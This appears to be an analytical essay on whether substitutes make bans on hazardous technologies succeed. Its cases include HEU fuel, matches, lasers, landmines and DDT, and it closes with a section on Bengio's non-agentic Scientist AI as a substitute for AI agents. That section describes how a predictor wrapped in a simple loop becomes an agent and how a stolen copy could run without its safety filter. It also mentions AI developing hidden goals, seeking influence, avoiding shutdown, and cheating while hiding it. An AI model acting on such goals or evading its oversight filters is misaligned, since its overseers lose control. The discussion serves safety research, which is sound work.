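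The bank might persuade a government that wants electricity and fears losing its fuel supply not to build its own enrichment plant. But a buyer must have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved findings that it has diverted nuclear material. These conditions are sensible, but they exclude a government that suppliers have cut off on suspicion of seeking weapons, which is the government with the strongest argument for building its own plant.

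### Converting research reactors

Research reactors make neutrons for experiments and for producing isotopes. Many of their designers chose HEU because it packs a lot of uranium-235 into a small core, which gives an intense supply of neutrons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied dozens of countries with such reactors and the HEU to run them.

In 1978 the United States began helping reactor operators convert to low-enriched fuel. When enrichment falls from 93 per cent to just under 20 per cent, a core needs about 4.7 times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235, and slightly more in practice because the extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Engineers therefore developed denser fuels to fit the additional uranium into the same space. In many reactors the new fuel could replace the old without a new core design.

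The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the programme, announced its latest conversion in December 2025. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes the conversion of a small reactor at Kyoto University, which required a new uranium-molybdenum fuel and a decade of work by four countries.

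The figure of 111 overstates what the substitute fuel achieved because it includes reactors that closed. It probably also includes five isotope plants, as did an earlier total of 109 in NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money*, from about 2017, counted 68 converted reactors, so closures may account for as much as a third of the total.

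The most powerful reactors are the hardest to convert because existing low-enriched fuels cannot match their performance. Six are in the United States. Around 2017, the government planned to convert the last of these in 2032. In early 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration was still planning four more years of tests on the replacement fuel.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract HEU for a weapon from its French and Soviet research reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. If the fuel had been low-enriched, Saddam Hussein would still have wanted a weapon, but he would not have had this quick source of material. The US National Academies prefer eliminating such material to guarding it for a similar reason: security is "by definition impermanent". The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that in 2026 an American-led team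 removed nuclear material from a closed research reactor in Venezuela that was built in the 1960s.

### The medical isotope condition

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a short-lived radioactive tracer, for heart and bone scans. It comes from molybdenum-99, which producers make by irradiating small pieces of uranium, called targets, in a reactor. For decades most producers used targets made of highly enriched uranium (HEU), much of it from the United States. Low-enriched targets yield the same isotope, but producers need about five times as much uranium and have to adapt their plants to process it.

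In 1992 Congress allowed exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) only to foreign operators that would switch to low-enriched fuel or targets once suitable ones existed. In 2005, after lobbying by isotope producers, it relaxed the rule for five countries. Ageing reactors in Canada and the Netherlands later broke down, causing isotope shortages in 2009 and 2010. After that, Congress wanted to secure the isotope supply as well as end HEU exports.

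Under the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for medical isotope production would end seven years after the law took effect, provided the energy and health secretaries certified that enough molybdenum-99 was available without HEU (Federal Register, 2020). If there was not enough, the government could postpone the ban for up to six years.

Producers converted at different speeds. Fornell (2019) reported that the Belgian producer IRE had applied for another export licence shortly before the deadline. In January 2020 the energy secretary found the supply insufficient, and the government postponed the ban for two years (Department of Energy, *Exports of U.S-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium for Medical Isotope Production*, 2020). The government certified an adequate supply in December 2021, and its notice took effect on 2 January 2022 (Department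 of Energy, 2021). The last export licence for isotope production dated from April 2020, according to *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021) by IPFM, an international panel of arms control researchers.

The government also paid for alternatives. Physics Today's *DOE medical isotope campaign nears completion* lists awards of $37 million, $35 million and $13 million to three American companies. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had paid hospitals an extra $10 a dose for isotopes made without HEU since 2013. Most of the qualifying supply came from established foreign producers that had switched to low-enriched targets, rather than from the American newcomers.

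This availability condition worked better than the one for mercury in vinyl chloride, partly because the producers could not block the finding. The law's test was also narrower than whether an alternative was "feasible", since officials could compare the amount of isotope on sale with the amount American patients needed.

### When the hazard is what the user wants

Ozone damage was a by-product of hairspray made with CFCs, so buyers lost nothing by switching to a spray without them. The weapons potential of highly enriched uranium is also a by-product for a hospital or a physicist, but it is the reason a government that wants the option of a weapon has the material. Whether the harm is a by-product or the purpose therefore depends on the user as well as the hazard, and this distinction applies even more plainly to weapons themselves.

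Suppose an enrichment plant is worth 100 million a year to each of two governments:

| What the plant provides | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for reactors | 80 | 30 |
| Protection against being cut off | 20 | 20 |
| The option of a weapon | 0 | 50 |
| Loss if it buys fuel and can use a fuel bank | 10 | 60 |

The last row assumes that bought fuel fully replaces the plant's output and that the bank provides half the protection. A better bank could eliminate A's loss, but B would still lose 50 million even with a perfect one. To persuade B, other countries would have to offer something unrelated to fuel, such as a security guarantee, or threaten sanctions that would cost B more than that. They may also struggle to tell A from B, because B has reason to describe its plant as A would.

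### Iran and the United Arab Emirates

A foreign supply of fuel did not stop Iran from developing its own enrichment. In 2005 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, and to take back the spent fuel, but Iran kept building centrifuges. In 2009 France, Russia and the United States offered to exchange most of Iran's low-enriched uranium for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The deal collapsed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent itself.

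Iran's leaders said that foreign suppliers were unreliable, and they had some evidence: Iran had invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s but received none of its uranium after the 1979 revolution. This grievance could justify a small plant making reactor fuel, but it does not explain why, by June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level none of its civil reactors used. The IAEA had also concluded in 2015 that Iran carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

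The United Arab Emirates (UAE) banned enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in 2009 and made the same commitment in a nuclear agreement with the United States. It then bought four South Korean reactors, which now produce about a quarter of its electricity, and signed contracts with several foreign fuel suppliers. The fuel bank did not exist when the UAE adopted the ban, and it would fuel all four reactors for only about six months.

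Both countries could buy fuel abroad, so its availability cannot explain the difference. But the UAE is an easy case because it had no enrichment plant to give up, wanted American cooperation, and had close military ties with the United States. Its agreement also allows it to ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

### The 20 per cent line

Some companies want to run new power reactors on uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). It suits small reactors because it contains more energy for its volume. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the 20 per cent line is misleading because uranium enriched to less than that can be practical for weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' summary of the article, *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched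 Uranium Fuel* (2024), calls for a government security review to set restrictions before HALEU becomes a standard fuel.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, disputed the article in an open letter. Hruby (2025) took a middle position in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*. According to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), she said the risk depends on the reactor type and the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form, and that her agency was finalising plans for a study by the National Academies.

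HALEU is also the safer substitute in the conversion programme, and the Kyoto reactor switched to it from HEU. Even if Kemp and colleagues are right, the conversions were worthwhile, because they replaced a more dangerous material and research reactors generally need little fuel. The new power reactors could increase the risk, however, because they would mostly use HALEU where today's reactors use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, puts their needs at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

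### American policy since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that promotes recycling and reprocessing nuclear fuel. He also told the Department of Energy to stop diluting surplus weapons plutonium and burying it in New Mexico, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. The Department of Energy (2026) is now negotiating with five companies over the use of nearly 20 tonnes of the plutonium for reactor fuel and research. The companies would pay for the processing plants.

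The department also wants states to host "innovation campuses" that could combine enrichment, reprocessing and waste disposal. POWER's *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE's Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) reports 28 applications. On 1 December the department named Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma as the first states to draft agreements, which are not yet final, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026) reports that Congress would first have to pass supporting legislation. The department has also offered up to $50 million to eight projects on fuels containing plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026).

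*The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes a letter from three Democratic legislators, who object that the United States cannot discourage other countries from using plutonium while using it itself. France, Britain and Japan ignored the American example after 1977, which suggests that it has limited influence. But a country finds it harder to refuse an ally something it does itself. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which it had pressed to abandon reprocessing half a century earlier.

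The companies negotiating for the plutonium want it for energy rather than weapons. Jacob DeWitte, the head of the reactor company Oklo, calls plutonium a "bridge fuel" because his industry cannot get enough enriched uranium. Russia was the main supplier until 2022, and American enrichment plants are still expanding to replace it. With enough uranium fuel, the companies would have much less reason to use plutonium, but many of them need uranium enriched to the level that Kemp and colleagues warn about.

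## Have bans succeeded without substitutes, or failed with them?

CFCs, leaded petrol, asbestos and mercury all had substitutes for some of their uses when governments restricted them. That proves little without a comparison with hazards that stayed legal. If, for example, 9 out of 10 banned hazards had a substitute, and so did 27 out of 30 hazards that nobody banned, the proportion would be 90 per cent in both groups, and there would be no sign that substitutes made bans more likely.

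A good substitute is not always enough to end the use of a hazardous technology. Many countries, for example, kept selling leaded petrol long after unleaded was cheap. A ban that succeeded without a substitute would show that substitutes are not necessary either.

### Matches and phossy jaw

White phosphorus matches fit the popular claim better than most hazards. In the nineteenth century, matches that lit on any rough surface had white phosphorus, a poison, in their heads. Factory workers who breathed the fumes could develop "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone slowly died, and surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw. Investigators visited 15 of the 16 American match factories in about 1909 and found more than 150 cases (Ward 1926, *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*). European governments had required ventilation, mouthwash and dental checks, but workers kept falling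 ill.

The earliest substitute for white phosphorus matches was the safety match, which lights only on a strip of harmless red phosphorus on the box. Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, and the Danes got used to safety matches. Switzerland had similar substitutes when its ban took effect in 1881, but people protested that the matches factories could make without white phosphorus were poor, and the government repealed the ban in 1882.

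The French state owned the match industry and had to compensate sick workers. According to the US Bureau of Labor (1910), these payments reduced the state's profits, so it had experts look for a replacement for white phosphorus. Before France had any ban, they found phosphorus sesquisulphide, which lights on any rough surface, is practically non-poisonous and needs no great change to the factory. France stopped using white phosphorus in 1897, and Switzerland banned it again the next year.

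Manufacturers still worried about foreign competitors. Belgian companies said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban as soon as other countries adopted one. In 1906 seven countries signed the Berne Convention, which prohibited making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches. Sweden did not join. It banned their use domestically but let its factories make them for export until 1920.

In the United States, one company put thousands of boxes of sesquisulphide matches on sale in about 1905. They cost less than 5 per cent more to make than white phosphorus matches, but buyers did not know about phossy jaw and would not pay extra, so the company went back to white phosphorus. The Diamond Match Company, which held the American patent, offered to share it on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. President Taft publicly asked the company to release the patent, which it did on 28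 January 1911, according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). In April 1912 Congress imposed a tax of 2 cents per hundred white phosphorus matches, which priced them out of the market from July 1913.

Sesquisulphide made it possible to extend the ban to countries where people insisted on matches that strike anywhere. It did not cause the Finnish and Danish bans, and it could not take over the American market by itself. American manufacturers needed the law to make them all switch together, and they needed access to Diamond's patent so that Diamond would not control the market once the law took effect.

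Some American fireworks makers wanted a ban even without a substitute. Three of them put white phosphorus in a popular children's toy, which killed children who mistook it for sweets. The makers were looking for a safer ingredient, but each expected its competitors to supply the toy if it stopped making it. One asked for a federal prohibition, and in January 1926 the trade association voted to support efforts to eliminate white phosphorus. The toy was a small part of the industry, so most members had little to lose from a ban.

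### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned against them since the 1980s, arguing that blindness is an exceptionally cruel injury and that the weapons might become cheap enough to spread. The United States opposed a ban until shortly before the agreement. A Chinese company had offered a portable blinding laser for sale that year.

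Armies did not need a substitute for blinding lasers, although no other weapon blinds soldiers in the same way. They could stop an enemy with a rifle, and the agreement let them keep lasers that measure distance, dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors. Under the rule for comparing a ban's benefits with its losses, so little was lost that the ban was worthwhile even if the substitute was worth nothing. As far as is publicly known, the ban has largely held, though no war has yet given a government a strong reason to break it.

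### Anti-personnel mines

Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades and owned tens of millions of them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines "under any circumstances". Campaigners stressed that the mines keep killing civilians long after a war ends. A 1996 study for the Red Cross concluded that the mines' military value was too limited to justify the harm.

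The Mine Ban Treaty left its members some partial substitutes. It bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near, but not anti-vehicle mines or charges that a soldier fires by remote control. The United States looked for better substitutes, and in 1998 President Clinton said the country would join the treaty by 2006 if the military had found suitable ones by then. The army developed a system called Spider, in which sensors detect an intruder and a soldier decides whether to fire. But in 2004, before Spider was in service, President Bush dropped the plan to join.

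Russia and China also stayed out of the Ottawa Treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years because the treaty had made their use shameful. Stigma probably had some effect, but most of these countries also fought few wars in which they needed to hold a long front. Ninety-four member countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines.

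Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty only in 2012. In the early 2000s, supporters of anti-personnel mines there had argued that the country had no other way to slow an invading army, according to Forsal's *Odważny kraj zastawi pułapkę na Rosjan. Przerażającą broń ukryją pod ziemią*. Finland nevertheless destroyed more than a million of these mines.

Five countries near Russia announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. According to RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам. Инфографика*, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty during its war with Russia, although the UN says the treaty does not allow this. The treaty still has 162 members.

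The governments that left the Ottawa Convention, the landmine ban treaty, gave similar reasons. *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, cites the country's defence needs after Russia invaded Ukraine. President Alexander Stubb added that Finland has a long border with Russia, which never accepted the ban. Parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, Anna Savolainen's study for the Swedish defence research agency FOI, gives most weight to what the war in Ukraine taught Finland about Russian tactics, but also identifies political changes in Finland and the United States and Finland's own population and economy as causes.

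Substitutes for mines had improved since 1997. The Finnish peace organisation SaferGlobe (2025) argued against leaving the mine ban treaty because drones that wait for a target do a similar job, and a soldier can control when they explode. It added that mines soldiers could switch on and off electronically might be so similar to legal explosives that Finland would not need to leave the treaty to use them. In November 2024, 13 months before Estonia left the treaty, its prime minister, Kristen Michal, said the country was looking at "different options and new technologies" because it was a member, SpaceWar reported.

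The Finnish army plans to buy ordinary pressure and tripwire mines at about €100 each (Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*). These mines can stay armed for months without an operator, a battery or a radio link. Some modern mines disarm themselves, which makes them safer for civilians, but Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineering, told Rabechault (2026) that he would "rather not have them" (*In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines*). He explained that a war may outlast the three or four months before self-disarming mines stop working (Lrytas' *Suomijos miškuose kariai iš naujo mokosi dėti priešpėstines minas* (2026)).

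A ban can become more costly even while substitutes improve. Suppose that mines were worth 50 million a year to Finland in 2012 and that remote-controlled charges provided 40 million of this, so the ban cost 10 million. If the threat of invasion then raised the value of mines to 100 million, and drones raised the value of the substitutes to 70 million, the ban would cost 30 million.

### DDT on farms and in homes

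The insecticide DDT builds up in animals and thins the eggshells of birds of prey. The EPA banned nearly all its uses on American crops from the end of 1972. By then farmers were using less than a fifth as much as in 1959, partly because many insects had become resistant. Cotton growers, the main remaining users, could switch to methyl parathion, which breaks down faster but is much more poisonous to people. The EPA delayed the ban by about six months, partly so farmers could learn to handle the substitutes safely.

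DDT also kills or repels the mosquitoes that carry malaria when sprayed on the inside walls of houses. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, therefore lets countries use DDT against disease where they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. Health services can buy other insecticides and treated bed nets, but these often cost more or work less well where mosquitoes have become resistant.

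South Africa replaced DDT with pyrethroid insecticides in 1996. Mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids then returned, and malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back that year and cases fell sharply, although new drugs also helped. A substitute can therefore be available and effective, then stop working after a country has come to rely on it.

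### Surveys of technologies that people gave up

The research group AI Impacts has collected cases more widely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody expected to gain from but gave up because of concerns about harm to others, in order to learn when such concerns can overcome large incentives. This definition usefully excludes technologies that nobody wanted, but motives are hard to establish. For example, CFCs were an early candidate for the list, although DuPont expected restrictions to increase its profits.

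In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes a broader survey that also covers delays and projects that governments abandoned for other reasons. Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases but said many needed much more analysis. The cases include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries considered or began. He concludes that restraint was more common than national self-interest would predict, and that people underestimate it because they forget technologies that nobody built.

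Such a list can also overestimate restraint by counting technologies that would have failed anyway. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He accepts that motives are often hard to separate, and finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or reputation in only a few cases. In others, governments thought a weapon redundant because existing weapons, a kind of substitute, did the same job. He also warns that AI lacks some features that seem to have helped restraint, such as a long development period without profitable products.

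Neither project was designed to measure the effect of substitutes. To do that, researchers would have to choose hazards without knowing whether governments had banned them, then record how ready each substitute was at the time.

### Necessary or sufficient?

| | Restriction lasted | Restriction failed or came late |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitute | American CFC sprays; American matches after 1912 | Leaded petrol in many countries; American matches before 1912 |
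| Weak substitute or none | Danish matches; blinding lasers | Swiss matches in 1881; mines in five countries near Russia |

Bans have both succeeded and failed, with and without good substitutes, so a good substitute is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban to succeed. Being able to buy reactor fuel abroad, for example, did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. But these cases were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how much a substitute improves a ban's chances.

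The most convincing explanation for bans that lasted without a good substitute is that users did not much value what was banned. Armies hardly missed blinding lasers, and Danes could manage with safety matches. Stigma can also make a ban possible, but it did not keep Finland or Poland in the mine treaty once they feared invasion. Liability makes a hazard more expensive for whoever has to compensate the victims. It led France to look for a safer match, and lawsuits probably did much to reduce asbestos use in the United States before the 2024 ban.

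A good substitute may matter more for keeping a ban than for passing one. Switzerland repealed one match ban within two years, when the substitutes were poor, but kept a later one that followed the discovery of sesquisulphide. No ban among these cases held under pressure after taking away something its users valued highly and leaving them without a good substitute.

Even a failed ban can slow a return to the hazard. Finland destroyed its mines and no longer makes them, so it does not expect to start production until 2028, about two years after leaving the treaty.

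## Can non-agentic AI replace AI agents?

AI agents can write and run software or carry out long projects with little human direction, so banning them would take away something many users value. The proposed substitute is non-agentic AI, which explains, predicts and answers questions but leaves people to act on the answers. It could do much of the thinking in scientific research, but it would be a poor replacement when people want a job done rather than advice on how to do it.

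### How a Scientist AI would work

The most detailed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives each a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate how likely a possible answer to a question is to be true.

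For example, doctors might ask whether an experimental drug will shrink a tumour. Suppose the world model has three theories of why the tumour grows:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance the drug works if it is | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty enzyme | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Inflammation | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Virus | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The inference machine would add up the last column to get 53 per cent. A system that relied only on the leading theory would get 70 per cent, which is overconfident. Real problems have far too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would approximate the calculation.

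Most of the available data is text written by people, who make mistakes and sometimes lie. The system would therefore record that somebody wrote a sentence, and estimate separately whether it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the example "Red is the best color", which the system would record only as something a particular person said. They expect that a system trained to explain what people write, rather than continue it, will not pick up the writers' goals.

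On the 2025 paper's account, an AI can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. A Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could only output probabilities, and its designers propose several measures to keep goals from emerging:

- Developers train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. Training therefore gives it no reason to steer events.
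- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system cannot choose among equally good answers for their effects. Contradictory questions have no single correct answer, and it should reject them.
- It keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan.
- Users can ask it to assume that its answer will have no effect on the world. This avoids self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote.
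- It favours short theories, and a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down. Ten extra binary digits make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system. It could help human scientists make discoveries, act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they seem too likely to cause harm, and help researchers find out whether anyone can safely build AI much more intelligent than people.

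### Earlier versions of the idea

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes his argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the result. Critics think a tool is easy to convert into an agent because only this last step is missing.

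Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, later proposed that advanced AI could be many specialised services instead of one general agent. He did not dismiss the dangers of agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a contribution to an online debate, quotes him as saying that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

Bengio's May 2023 essay *AI Scientists* proposed that governments ban powerful autonomous AI systems unless somebody proved them safe, and that people rely on an "AI Scientist" that only generated theories. A second neural network would answer questions. Bengio called it the "AI Agent" because anyone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow its instructions. In the 2025 design, the inference machine answers the questions, but it is part of the system described as non-agentic. A user can still ask it how to achieve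 a goal, although the new safeguards may stop it from developing goals of its own.

### Answers and actions

The table gives rough estimates of how ready non-agentic systems are for different tasks, using the four stages.

| Task | What a non-agentic system can supply | What people must still do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | The shape | Decide what to use it for | 3 |
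| Diagnosing from medical scans | A diagnosis and its probability | Examine and treat the patient | 3 for some conditions |
| Explaining and forecasting in any field | Hypotheses and probabilities | Check them and decide what to do | 1 for a Scientist AI |
| Fixing and running software | Suggested code | Run it, test it, report errors and ask again | 3 for the code, but it does not run it |
| Managing a long project | Plans and warnings | Nearly all the work | 1 for a Scientist AI, and only for the advice |
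| Operating equipment | Settings and instructions | Operate it, or program a machine to | Varies, and only for the advice |

The systems at stage three are mostly narrow. Ordinary chatbots can answer questions in almost any field and are already on sale, but developers train them to imitate people and then to please them. Bengio and colleagues argue that this training can give a chatbot goals that nobody intended. If they are right, these chatbots are not the safe substitute.

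A general Scientist AI has barely reached stage one. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished method for meeting them. It also assumes that a system trained largely on people's claims will learn to judge which are true, even in fields with few confirmed facts. The Scientist AI is closer to California's electric car battery in 1990 than to the replacement for CFC-12 in 1987, because researchers know what it has to do but not which design will do it.

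Further development would improve Scientist AI's answers but would not enable it to do the rest of an agent's work. Even a finished version could not repair a company's website by itself, because its designers deliberately left out the ability to act.

### Finding a drug

Drug discovery suits a non-agentic system fairly well, because much of it consists of choosing what to test.

| Step | Non-agentic system | People |
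|---|---|---|
| Find a cause to target | Proposes causes of the disease, with probabilities | Choose which to pursue |
| Find a compound | Ranks possible molecules | Make or buy the most promising |
| Test it in the laboratory | Suggests the most informative experiments | Run them and record the results |
| Test it on patients | Predicts useful doses and likely side effects | Get approval and consent, treat patients and watch for harm |
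| Learn from the results | Revises its theories after retraining | Add the results to the data and retrain it |

An experiment is informative when rival theories predict different results. If three theories of a tumour all predict that a compound will kill its cells in a dish, testing the compound there would not help researchers choose between them. Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate generator to suggest experiments, favouring those likely to reduce uncertainty the most. People would then run the experiments themselves or simulate them.

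The share of time an agent would save by replacing people depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose cells need eight days to grow in each round of tests, and people take one more day to read the system's advice and prepare the next round. An agent in control of the equipment would save at most one day in nine. Now suppose an AI repairs some software in 200 steps of ten seconds each. An agent would finish in 33 minutes, but if a programmer had to spend a minute checking and carrying out each step, the job would take nearly four hours, seven times as long. Trials on patients take years with or without an agent, so an agent would save a much larger share of the time in software than in medicine.

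Conventional automation can narrow the gap further. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that the company Potato uses a language model to propose ideas, while a separate program with fixed rules calculates volumes and manages liquid transfers. Potato's technology chief, Ryan Kosai, says that getting volumes only 95 per cent right can ruin an experiment. A laboratory can therefore automate much of its routine work without an AI agent, although somebody has to specify that work in advance.

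### Do tools turn into agents?

Gwern argues that AI agents have an advantage over non-agentic AI, for two reasons. The first is economic. People who ask for directions want to get somewhere, so a car that drives itself is worth more to them than a map. As an AI improves, the person who approves its actions becomes the slowest part of the process, and eventually a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including misplaced mouse clicks.

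The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A medical trial that can stop once the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs. An AI can similarly learn more by choosing which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so given enough data to learn when acting is useful, it should do at least as well as a tool.

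Much of what Gwern counts as action, however, takes place inside a computer. A program can choose its next training example without a bank account or control of a laboratory. The experiment generator would also give a Scientist AI some of the benefit of choosing its own data, though more slowly, because people would run the experiments. The argument that an agent can always behave like a tool addresses performance but not safety, since an agent that is able to hold back may still act against its owner's wishes.

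The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs to act in order to learn. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which suggests that a system can learn a lot without acting. But Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* attributes rapid progress in programming and scientific reasoning to a later kind of training, which rewards models for the series of actions that solves a problem. In the same article, Bengio rejects the idea that we need agents to get the benefits of AI. He has a good case for medical research, where answers are valuable and experiments are slow, but a weaker one for software.

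Gwern's economic argument is the stronger of the two, because it would hold even if tools and agents were equally intelligent. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the economic pressure to continue.

### A predictor in a loop

Anyone with access to a powerful predictor could turn it into an agent with a short program:

1. Give the predictor a goal and describe the current situation.
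2. Ask what a capable agent would do next.
3. Carry out the answer automatically, for instance by running code or sending an email.
4. Add the result to the description and repeat.

The predictor has no memory between questions, but the program can keep a record for it. Bengio and colleagues warn that users could turn a predictor into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident. The program is ordinary code, whereas the predictor takes enormous amounts of computing to train. A law that banned agents but allowed powerful predictors would therefore leave the most expensive part of an agent legal. Similarly, a uranium enrichment plant built to make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for weapons.

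The substitute would still remove part of the hazard. If the design works, the converted agent would pursue a goal somebody gave it rather than a hidden one that emerged in training, though this would not help if that person were malicious. Even with a harmless goal, some of the original danger could return, because the plans most likely to succeed may involve gaining money or influence, or avoiding shutdown. *Tools want to become agents*, another contribution to the online debate, argues that the best plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, since it is probably the most capable resource its owner has.

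The 2025 paper proposes that another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger, backed by security measures and law. In the later design this filter is separate from the predictor, so anyone who stole a copy of the predictor could run it without the filter. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that the risk of misuse is hardly a reason to oppose research on tools, because people could misuse the methods behind any safe AI to build a dangerous one. That is a fair defence of the research, but the same risk means that a regulator's restrictions on agents would also have to cover access to powerful predictors.

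Some researchers design AI systems from the start to run a loop of proposing and testing theories. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, describes a system called Albert. One part explores with laboratory tools, another proposes theories and experiments, and a third chooses which theory to test next.

### What LawZero and others have built

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models.

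LawZero's main result on safety by late 2026 is the mathematical argument it published that July. The argument sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

All the predictors that training could start from can be sorted into groups whose members fit the training target equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

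The formula is reassuring only if R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many false answers that are consistent with one another, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. These reasons are plausible, but they are not measurements of a trained system. The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated unintentional errors, interactions between predictors, and agents that people build on top of a predictor.

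LawZero is itself working on such agents. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". A separate program would take the actions, and a guardrail would check them. So the substitute's developers see it partly as a foundation for safer agents, rather than a permanent replacement for agents.

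The same announcement proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions. Later that month NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) intends to use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In a later CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio said that LawZero had moved towards shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. It now wants to show that a different training method can avoid producing AI systems that cheat and try to hide it. In January, Bengio had said he was "very convinced" that AI without hidden goals was possible, but Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that his confidence came from a line of research rather than a single finding.

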